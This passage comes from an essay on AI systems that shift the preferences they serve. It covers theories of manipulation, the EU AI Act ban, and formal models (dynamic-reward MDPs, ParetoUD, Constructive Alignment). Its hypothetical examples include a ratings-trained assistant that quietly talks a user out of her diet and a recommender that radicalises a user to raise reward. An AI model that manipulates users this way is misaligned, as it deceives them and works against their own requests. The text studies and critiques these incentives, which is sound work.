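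Edelman and colleagues still use authenticity as a criterion. They want the models to distinguish a person who reconsiders what is important, in a way she would endorse on further reflection, from one whose values drift under pressure or manipulation. A good model must therefore take into account both reflective endorsement and how the person came to hold her values. Recording people's reasons should make these requirements easier to apply, but the later Alice would remain a difficult case because her reasons may be coherent. She might say that she values a life without constant worry, and the assistant that soothed her could have given her that value too.

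Edelman and colleagues also want to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, which would help a platform distinguish friendship from compulsive scrolling. But most requests to an assistant are about tastes, and someone who asks for a burger should not need a value behind the request. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

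### Alice's meal and the missing grocer

In history (a), Alice can get other food but has decided against it, so the assistant orders the meal. Nussbaum's list protects her opportunity to eat well but doesn't require her to take it. Only a strong substantive account that requires people's choices to serve their objective interests would give grounds to object to the order, and it would also give grounds to object to mountaineering.

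We can't distinguish history (b) from (a) by the content of Alice's preference, because she asks for the same meal with the same risk to her health. Her income and the local shops could also be the same in both. The norms of a social role are more useful here because they apply to the assistant's conduct. Alice asked for help with eating well, and the assistant spent months making her care less about it. A dietitian who did that would have failed at her job even if her client left happy. The assistant therefore should not treat Alice's contentment as proof that her old instruction no longer applies. A thick model might support the same conclusion if it included the assistant's part in her change of mind.

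These views handle history (c) best. An assistant ordering Alice's dinner tonight can reasonably follow her taste for fast food, since at current prices it may be the best meal she can get. Her lack of interest in other food is a poor guide for a council deciding whether to support a grocer in her neighbourhood. The assistant and the council can give her preference different weight because they have different jobs, and neither has to conclude that she is incapable of running her life. The council should still ask her what she wants, because she may prefer a bus to the market across town, which the council could not have learned from a list of capabilities.

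## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

A rule that excludes preferences formed by manipulation needs a definition of manipulation, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. They usually place it between rational persuasion and coercion, but plenty of innocent influence falls there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. The interviewer learns very little about the candidate from one day's clothes, but it would be odd to accuse the candidate of manipulation.

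History (b) is a good test for the rival definitions because nobody told Alice's assistant to soothe her. Suppose it learned to do so from her ratings and never lied. When she mentioned a high blood pressure reading, it replied, truthfully, that a single reading means little and that constant worry is unhealthy too. After months of such replies, she stopped checking her blood pressure.

### Bypassing reason

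On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, and Mele says something similar about Beth's brainwashers. But much everyday manipulation requires the target to think. A father who tells his daughter, "Go to the party, I'll just sit here on my own," needs her to work out how he will feel. If the account is broadened to cover any non-rational influence, it includes the father's remark, but it also includes wearing a suit to an interview and putting photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

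Massimo Renzo proposes that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons, intending her to respond badly. This account describes the father better, but it leaves open whether the reasons that count are the ones the daughter thinks she has or the ones she actually has, which may differ.

Alice's assistant did not bypass her reasoning in the strict sense, since she read its replies and found them sensible. But she responded badly to a good reason for watching her blood pressure. On Renzo's account, the assistant manipulated her only if it intended her to respond badly, and it is unclear whether it intended anything.

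### Trickery

Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, so deception is one kind of manipulation. Another is provoking an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Iago does both to Othello, by giving him false beliefs about his wife and making him jealous without cause.

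Nagging is a counterexample. A teenager asks for a new phone forty times, and his mother buys it to make him stop. She has no false beliefs, and her irritation is appropriate. In 2025 Noggle revised his account so that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, which include giving in against one's better judgement. The revised account covers the mother if she thinks she shouldn't buy the phone, but not if she reasonably decides that a quiet house is worth the money.

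The trickery account fits Alice's case quite well. She is calmer than her health warrants and pays too little attention to her blood pressure, even though everything she read was true. But in Noggle's original version, the manipulator tries to make the target violate standards that the manipulator accepts, and the assistant may have no standard for how worried Alice should be. Some philosophers use objective standards instead, but making someone violate those isn't enough for manipulation, because a doctor who misreads a chart and honestly tells Alice she is fine also leaves her too calm without manipulating her.

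Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* grants that the trickery view handles many typical cases and avoids the counterexamples to its main rivals, but argues that it still fails. His own account drops the requirement that the manipulator try to induce a fault.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their full definition also requires the manipulator to act intentionally and exploit weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. This view has been especially influential in research on technology. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, still defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. Defining manipulation as hidden influence also offers a good explanation of what is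 wrong with it, since people can't resist an influence they don't know about.

The nagging teenager is a counterexample here too, because his mother knows exactly what he is doing and what he wants. Some hidden influence looks harmless or unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and customers will take more of whatever it is. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, sometimes argue that deliberately putting the fruit there can't be manipulative if something has to go there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who shoves a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

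Alice could read every message, but she couldn't see the pattern or know that her own ratings had produced it. The influence was therefore hidden, and it exploited a common weakness, since most people like hearing that they needn't worry. Suppose the app had displayed a notice explaining that training on ratings makes the assistant reassuring. The notice would have removed most of the secrecy, but Alice might have read it and been soothed anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

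### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's account, manipulators use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the target to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. They need not intend to trick anyone. The father and the teenager both qualify because each uses whatever works.

This account seems to fit the assistant best. Training favoured replies that earned high ratings, whether or not they showed Alice how worried she should be. But the account may be too broad, because training also selected the assistant's cake recipes for their ratings, and nobody would call a good recipe manipulative. The difference is probably that Alice rates a recipe after eating the cake, so her rating depends on whether the advice was sound, while her rating of a soothing message depends on how she feels a minute later.

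People can be indifferent to reasons without manipulating anyone. A host who dims the lights to relax her guests gives them no reason to relax. A salesman who chooses his reasons carefully can still manipulate a customer by giving her six sound reasons to buy a car and steering her away from every reason not to.

Such cases lead Shlomo Cohen to argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. He treats it as a cluster of features that make influence resemble operating a machine, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects the target doesn't want. The influence of Alice's assistant has several of these features, so it is fairly manipulative even if the assistant intended nothing. Like Ammann's criterion for value change, this account allows for degrees. But Cohen also counts the small manoeuvres that put a shy guest at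 ease as manipulation, and denies that manipulation is typically bad. On his view, it would be a mistake to discount a preference just because manipulation helped form it.

### Buss's challenge

Sarah Buss denies that the duty not to manipulate people has much to do with autonomy. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that the manipulator usually relies on her doing so. She also argues that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since it is common and often valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate with charm and careful self-presentation.

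If she is right, people can be manipulated into preferences that are still their own, and freedom from manipulation is a poor test of authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible replies. One is that false beliefs and pressure may leave people's values intact but make them less able to achieve what they value, which is plausibly a loss of some kind of autonomy. The other is that the courtship an autonomous person would accept may not be the wrongful kind of manipulation.

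Both replies are reasonable, but Buss's point about choice also seems weaker when the manipulation changes what someone cares about. A man who lies to Alice about which restaurant is open leaves her free to pursue her diet, though she may do it badly. The assistant weakened her concern for the diet itself, so although she still chooses her dinner, she chooses it using preferences the assistant has influenced.

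Sophie Gibert argues instead that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Alice had asked for help with eating well, and perhaps the assistant wronged her by working against that request. This would justify limiting the assistant's conduct even if Buss is correct, but it would not show that Alice's new preference is any less her own.

### Four axes for AI systems

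Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with a mind and a motive. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider systems that may manipulate people even though no designer intended it, and sort possible definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour, roughly, if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decision, through the things it affects, to its reward. For Alice's assistant, one path is:

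$$\text{soothing reply} \;\rightarrow\; \text{less worry} \;\rightarrow\; \text{higher rating}$$

The assistant's reward depends on Alice's state of mind, so the assistant has an incentive to change it. A longer planning horizon gives the assistant more opportunity to do so. A system that maximises her ratings over a year might gradually talk her out of a diet, even though no single reply could.

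An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, since the system may never learn the behaviour that would earn the reward. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative ways of talking from novels and websites even if nothing in its later training rewards them. The diagram also depends on someone choosing the right variables, and a system may not represent Alice's beliefs, moods and preferences as separate things.

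Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't assent has been coerced. That seems too simple, because the mother who bought the phone didn't welcome the nagging but did have alternatives. In practice, almost nobody understands how these systems work, and even their designers don't in some respects, so on a loose standard nearly everything the systems do is covert.

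The harm axis concerns whether the influence left the person worse off than she would otherwise have been. Assessing this requires a baseline and a judgement about which changes are bad. Some researchers propose avoiding that judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would include a maths tutor's attempts to change what its pupils believe, though a tutor that never did so would be useless. It would also include influence that a person requests, as Alice did when she asked for help with her diet.

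### What a trained system intends

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They want to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative message that a system produces once while trying out replies at random. They are not claiming that such a system has a mind, or excusing its designers.

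Hal Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed more specific conditions for intent, modelled on criminal law. A system intends a result if it has alternative actions, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The assistant had alternatives, and its training rewarded the outcome. It could observe Alice's ratings and probably her calmer messages. It is hard to say whether it foresaw anything, because we can't simply read a language model's picture of the world.

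Another proposed test of intent is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If developers retrained the assistant on people who gave reassurance low ratings, it would presumably stop soothing users. But this may show only that training adapts the assistant's behavior to its raters. Once trained, the assistant might keep soothing users who hated being soothed, just as a moth bred to match dark bark stays dark on a pale tree. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the assistant worked out during a conversation that Alice was easier to please when calm, and chose its words accordingly.

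If an assistant influences people without intending to, we could stop requiring intent for manipulation, deny that the assistant manipulates anyone, or say that it manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also ask whether its developers are manipulators. Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. Developers who aimed for high ratings and never checked how the assistant obtained them might meet a similar standard.

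Intent probably matters less than this debate suggests when choosing among Alice's preferences. It affects whom we should blame, but her worry faded for the same poor reason whether the assistant planned it or training merely favoured replies that had this effect. A regular pattern that persists because it earns reward is not a random accident, and it is enough to cast doubt on the preference.

### The European Union's legal test

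Legislators could not wait for philosophers to agree. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative practices. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The test has five parts:

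- *Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.* According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act does not cover research and development before that point, apart from testing in the real world. The training that made the assistant soothing is therefore outside the ban, but releasing the assistant is not.
- *The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.* The law firm Wiggin reports that the European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images and sounds that people cannot consciously register but that still affect them. The soothing was not subliminal in this sense or plainly deceptive, so the question is whether it was purposefully manipulative.
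- *The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.* Alice's eating habits changed a good deal, and an effect is enough.
- *The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have.* Alice had the relevant facts, but months of selective reassurance may have impaired her ability to weigh them. Without it, she would probably have kept to her diet.
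- *This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.* The harm may be to the person herself or to others. Alice has health problems, so lasting damage is possible, but someone would need evidence of it.

The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* interprets the word in terms of incentives, intent and covertness, and takes intent to mean a systematic pattern rather than humanlike reasoning. The Future of Privacy Forum and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) both read the Commission's guidelines as applying the ban even where no human intended to manipulate or deceive. On that reading, the developers could not defend themselves just by pointing out that nobody told the assistant to soothe Alice.

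They might have a better defence on harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission considers some systems unlikely to cause significant harm, including AI companions that increase engagement without manipulative practices. An assistant that cheers up healthy users would probably be treated the same way, but one that talks a patient out of her diet is more likely to fall under the ban.

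The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). National market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcing it. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the penalty rules took effect in August 2025. The Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025 and issued a version dated 29 July that year. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the article means, including how much weight to give the word "purposefully".

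The legal test is narrower than the philosophical accounts because it requires significant harm. If the assistant had used the same methods to make Alice prefer jazz, it might have manipulated her without breaking the law. The article limits what companies may do to people, but it doesn't cover whether an assistant should satisfy preferences that a banned system has already produced.

### Is there anything to define?

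Some AI safety researchers doubt that manipulation has a precise definition, or at least one that could constrain a very capable AI. They think the everyday concept depends on treating a person's will as uncaused. Suppose Bob tells Carla that a button opens a door, and she presses it and sets off an alarm. We trace the alarm back through Carla to Bob's wish and stop there, even though that wish has causes too, as do Carla's deepest values. A system that could predict Carla very well would find her upbringing, her hunger and its own last message among the causes of what she wants, but no point where outside influence stopped and her will began.

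On this view, much of the remaining difference between counsel and manipulation is whether we approve of the influence. People who are good at changing minds usually think of themselves as inspiring. Similarly, an AI system with a rule against manipulation and some other strong goal might gradually talk people into whatever the goal required while classifying it all as advice.

Simple rules for preventing manipulation don't work. A rule against changing what people want would stop a system from telling them important truths that might change what they want. A rule against steering people towards particular beliefs would make the system a bad teacher, since good teachers do this when they keep trying new explanations until a confused pupil understands.

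The most promising reply is that manipulation can be defined without assuming an uncaused will. Bob gave Carla a false belief, she acted on it, and the result served his aims at the expense of hers. This describes only causes. Causes can also differ in ways that even a perfect predictor would have to recognise. A good doctor's reassurance would have depended on Alice's blood pressure, while the assistant's did not, and this difference exists whether or not anyone approves of what the assistant did.

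Like the debunking argument about the baobab pill, this reply is stronger for beliefs than for tastes and basic values. But people can still judge in advance which changes to their values they would trust. Most would refuse heroin even though they expect that trying it would make them want more. A system could ask people about such cases, follow their answers and check with them when a case is doubtful. This approach relies on human judgement instead of a definition, which is probably good enough for an assistant that orders dinner but much less safe for a system that can change the judgements it relies on.

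## When the system can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy

Standard value learning fits a single fixed reward function to a person and treats whatever she says later as more evidence about that function, so it cannot represent a system that changes the judgements it relies on. Carroll and colleagues devised the dynamic-reward model to represent cases like Alice's.

### A person whose reward function can change

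The usual model of an AI system making a series of decisions is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, adds the different conditions the person could be in:

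$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. Each θ in the set Θ is a condition Alice could be in, and *R*_θ is the reward function she would have in that condition. The transition function *T* gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the system's action. An action can therefore change what happens to Alice, how she scores what happens, or both.

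Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state because it covers everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. They define *R*_θ as what the best available reward-learning method would output if someone ran it on the person in that state. They are suitably modest in not claiming that *R*_θ captures what the person truly wants. But their definition also means that the model represents reflection, a bad mood and a successful deception in the same way, as changes from one θ to another.

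Alice can also score situations in which her cognitive state would be different. While she still worries about her health, she can give a very low score to a future in which she eats burgers without worrying. Her later self may score the same future highly. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best by all of them, nobody needs to decide which reward function counts.

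Designers can treat θ as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it, but they still have to make that decision. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has decided how to score a whole history of states, actions and changes in the person. Their proof does not show how to score the history.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Suppose a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once he is one, he wants it always to show them, even if he were to stop being one. The case is therefore normatively ambiguous. The scores are:

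| | Show the videos | Do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

(The scores for doing nothing come from a parallel case that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the reward function Bob has at that step. Ordinary Bob scores the first videos, and the conspiracy theorist scores the rest. Over a horizon of *H* steps, the totals are:

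$$\text{always show: } -100 + 100(H-1) \qquad\qquad \text{never show: } 10H$$

Over two steps, showing the videos earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist straight away and keep him one. A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as best for Bob at every horizon, which cannot be right for real-time reward with these scores. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

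A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob gains far more than he loses if the scores are correct, but adding up the scores assumes that his two selves use the same scale. The defender could also say that if ordinary Bob really minded, he would have given the videos a score low enough to outweigh all the later steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own scores, and each self would keep giving more extreme scores to outweigh the other's, without end.

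They also describe a case in which a system that maximizes real-time reward acts against what both selves prefer. A person's original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while her influenced self gives 25 and 20, so both prefer that the system leave her alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, but influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences her because her influenced self gives higher scores to both options. This is a better objection than Bob's case because it doesn't require anyone to choose between the selves. A defender of real-time reward would have to show that the influenced person is really better off, and a learned reward function is poor evidence of that.

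### Eight ways to score a changing person

Real-time reward is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Each gives a different answer to the question of which preferences count.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Motive | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, those the person has then | The person living through a moment should judge it | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
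| Final reward | Those she has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it pays even more to change her |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | A system that ignores her later preferences should have no reason to change them | It can lock her into old preferences, and can still change her as a means to satisfying them |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | She can change in her own way | The system gets no credit for helping her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
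| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Once influence is impossible, satisfying her at each moment looks safe | Often the system can do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | A system that ignores the future has no reason to prepare her for it | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
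| Privileged reward | One set picked as correct | Some preferences are better guides than others | Someone has to pick, and satisfying that set can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | None of her possible selves should lose out because the system exists | Often the system can do nothing |

The developers of Alice's assistant trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, which is closest to real-time or final reward. Ordinary chatbot training can also resemble final reward, because a rater reads a whole reply before judging it, and early flattery may make the rater judge the rest more favourably. But if we count each reply as a single step, the same training looks myopic. These comparisons are fairly loose because they assume, for example, that the system can identify a person's cognitive state and that people in the same state change in the same ways. Otherwise,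 the learned reward is an unplanned mixture across different people and moods.

Maximising initial reward would have protected Alice from the soothing, but it can also reinforce harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that maximises initial reward would encourage them, even if he was going to question them later. Retraining it on his newer preferences might not help, because by then he may ask for more of that encouragement.

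They also use a cooking game in which people enjoy a task more each time they do it. A player who likes only serving finished soups wanders over to the onions and is about to put one in a pot. If she does, she will start to enjoy cooking with onions and spend less time serving. A robot that maximises her initial reward therefore blocks her way. A robot that maximises her real-time reward might instead block the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys onions has more to enjoy. Ammann's criterion for legitimate value change would probably count against both preventing her from developing the taste and pushing her into it.

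Privileged reward is the most direct way to build an authenticity test into the model. Designers could privilege Alice's informed preferences or her extrapolated volition. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if someone picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but picking one requires the theory of authenticity that designers still lack. Even with the right choice, Alice may not keep the privileged preferences, because satisfying an ambition can turn someone against it, as with a reluctant poet.

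### Planning less far ahead

Influencing Bob is worthwhile for the system only over three or more steps, so designers might shorten its horizon, the number of steps over which it plans. A system that plans over two steps would not influence him. Shorter horizons also rule out influence that takes many steps to carry out.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports this worry about long horizons, for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that the system cannot undo. If the average reward per step is eventually higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, real-time reward favours influence whenever the horizon is long enough. An early loss of reward, however large, matters less as the number of later steps grows.

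But some forms of influence work immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it. A system with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a system that plans further ahead may stop using clickbait and learn to make people addicted instead.

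There may be no safe intermediate horizon either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, because it reduces reward at first and its later rewards steadily shrink. In a more contrived example, influence is best always and only when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose only one video at a time, but it chose the one it predicted would lead to the longest viewing session. If engineers repeatedly deploy a recommender like this, record how long people watch, and retrain it, then under idealised conditions it converges on the policy that a system planning over the whole session would choose. A rule requiring short horizons would therefore have to cover both what the system predicts and how engineers retrain it.

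### Comparing the person with how she would have been

A more direct approach is to measure influence against a baseline, the course Alice's preferences would have taken without the system. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, which always does nothing, and compare the probabilities of the different courses. A policy π influences her if

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \;\neq\; P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

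Natural-shifts reward scores actions using the preferences a person would have had under this baseline. Suppose that, without the assistant, Alice would have had a 70 per cent chance of still wanting her diet by spring and a 30 per cent chance of having given it up. If ordering a burger is worth −10 to her in the first case and 5 in the second, its score is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5. The assistant cannot raise this score by soothing her, because the percentages are calculated as if the assistant were absent.

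In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed judging a system's plans by the person's current reward function, so that the system would not gain by changing it. This is close to initial reward. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Everitt developed path-specific objectives, which use causal diagrams like the one for Alice's assistant. Such an objective scores a soothing reply as though her worry had taken its natural course, so the assistant gets no credit for reducing her worry but could still earn credit for a good recipe. Carroll and colleagues trace their natural-shifts objective partly to path-specific objectives and partly to their own earlier work on recommendation systems.

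Path-specific objectives rely on the assumption that influence a system has no reason to seek will usually be harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt called a situation "stable" when this is true, but Carroll and colleagues say their own simulated recommender showed that many real situations are probably not stable. A system rewarded only for acting at random has no reason to change anyone's preferences, but the random videos it recommends may change them anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that an objective gives an incentive to influence people whenever every best policy influences them, even as a side effect.

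Natural-shifts reward can produce such side effects. In the clickbait example, users who have never seen clickbait would choose it over ordinary news. The objective always uses these preferences to score the system, so the highest-scoring policy is to serve clickbait indefinitely. The users become disillusioned, but this does not affect the score because it would not have happened without the system.

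Under this baseline, an assistant also gets no reward for changing someone for the better. An AI maths tutor might teach a bored pupil to love proofs, but natural-shifts reward would still score its lessons by the bored pupil's tastes. Constrained real-time reward would forbid the change. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

A baseline without the system still includes everyone else's influence. If a restaurant chain's chatbot has already soothed Alice, her natural course starts from there, and an assistant that restored her old concern would count as influencing her. Paul's desire to donate, which came from the retreat centre, would likewise be part of his baseline. If most assistants on the market soothe their users, Alice might have used another just like this one in its absence, and the comparison would show almost no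 influence. The comparison resembles a historical account of authenticity, but it considers only the part of a person's history that involves this system.

Someone also has to define inaction. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site that ranks posts by votes might show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The default is even less clear for an assistant that Alice asks for advice, because refusing to answer could affect her more than a dull answer would.

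### Diana's personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as in Bob's example, with nudges in place of videos.

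Many people would trust ordinary Bob over the conspiracy theorist, but energetic Diana over tired Diana. If they are right, the better judge is Bob before the influence and Diana after it. Any objective that considers only the scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so whether the influence is legitimate can't depend only on the formal structure. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that nudging Diana is definitely right, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

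One reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Perhaps the videos deceived Bob, while Diana knew what the trainer was for and chose to install it. With such facts added, an objective could treat the cases differently, so the result does not rule out a formal rule for identifying legitimate influence. But someone would first have to decide that deception and consent matter, and how much. The debates over historical accounts and definitions of manipulation were about these same facts, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can collect all of them in practice.

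The model's reward functions score states and actions, so Diana also can't directly express a second-order preference, such as wanting to become more energetic but not more anxious about her weight. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change from one θ to another. That might help, since Diana could say in advance which changes she welcomes, but her answer would still depend on when the trainer asked.

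### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, tries to allow helpful influence without deciding which self is right. It first requires unambiguous desirability, the "UD" in the name. A policy passes if every reward function the person could come to have rates its outcome at least as highly as the outcome of inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

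Here *EU*_θ is the expected total reward, measured by *R*_θ throughout. The system then picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by the rest.

Unambiguous desirability works like a demand for endorsement from several points of view. Carroll and colleagues compare it with a debate about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, so he requires her approval both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends his test to many steps and to selves she might never become.

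It permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to do either. Taylor's possible future selves, the cook and the teacher, disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. In Bob's case, the system is only permitted to do nothing, because his ordinary self would veto the videos.

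Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes. This seems right as a prediction about real cases, though Taylor's case shows that inaction loses when every possible self prefers something else. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is very cautious, and suggest that designers should reconsider whether to build a system that has no unambiguously good action available.

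Another difficulty is that Θ includes every self that some policy could produce, however bad the policy. Alice's assistant could soothe her until she resents any mention of vegetables. That possible Alice would object to reminders about the diet, so the assistant might have to withhold the help that the actual Alice requested. The more ways a system could change a person, the more possible selves must agree before it can act. Requiring their agreement is a sensible precaution with a powerful system, but it gives a veto to selves that would exist only if the system misbehaved.

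### The five constraints of Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, presents a formal model of their proposal to govern how AI systems affect people's preferences. The model tracks how the state of the world, the person's layered preferences θ and her beliefs change over time. It separates the system's actions from the interaction structure, which is how the system presents options and asks for input. In Alice's case, the soothing replies are actions, while the rating button that made soothing worthwhile is part of the interaction structure, which her assistant's developers chose.

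The system tries to maximise an estimate of her well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* The total conflict between layers of her preferences, such as a craving and a long-term commitment, must stay below a limit.
- *Reflective endorsement.* At the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. Her final preferences determine how dissatisfied she is.
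- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy. The baseline need not be inaction. For a tutoring system, it might be a human tutor.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The system must not be expected to increase the factual error in beliefs that shape her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

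Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but designers set them, and the user might not share them. The first four have formulas, although many of the quantities in them are still undefined. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and expect its requirements to be stricter for systems with more influence, so a calculator would need much less scrutiny than an AI companion that someone talks to every night.

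Bounded influence is the most important of the five for history (b). At each time *t*, it measures the distance *d* between the average preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

This distance must always stay within a cap, and its sum over time must stay within a budget. Suppose we measure Alice's concern for her health on a scale from 0 to 10, and it would have stayed at 8 without the assistant. If the assistant lowers it by 0.05 a day, it will reach 2 after 120 days. A cap of 1 would stop the soothing after about 20 days.

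Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. It would allow a sudden shift of 0.9 and forbid a shift of 2 spread over ten years. The budget also counts the distance at every step, so changes use more of it the longer they last. A shift of 1 point that lasts a year uses 365 units, whereas a shift of 6 points that wears off after 30 days uses 180. A slowly acquired love of jazz might therefore use more of the budget than a brief frenzy caused by a system.

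Comparing averages also misses some kinds of influence. If a system pushes a moderate voter to the far left or the far right with equal probability, her average position doesn't change, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probabilities of the outcomes. Kanwal and Tran could adopt the same comparison without changing the rest of their framework.

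They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In history (c), where Alice has had no affordable alternative to fast food, she would continue not to want anything else if the system did not intervene. A baseline in which she has a decent grocer nearby would allow the system to change her preferences more, but choosing it requires a view about what circumstances she should have had.

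### Is the final endorsement safe?

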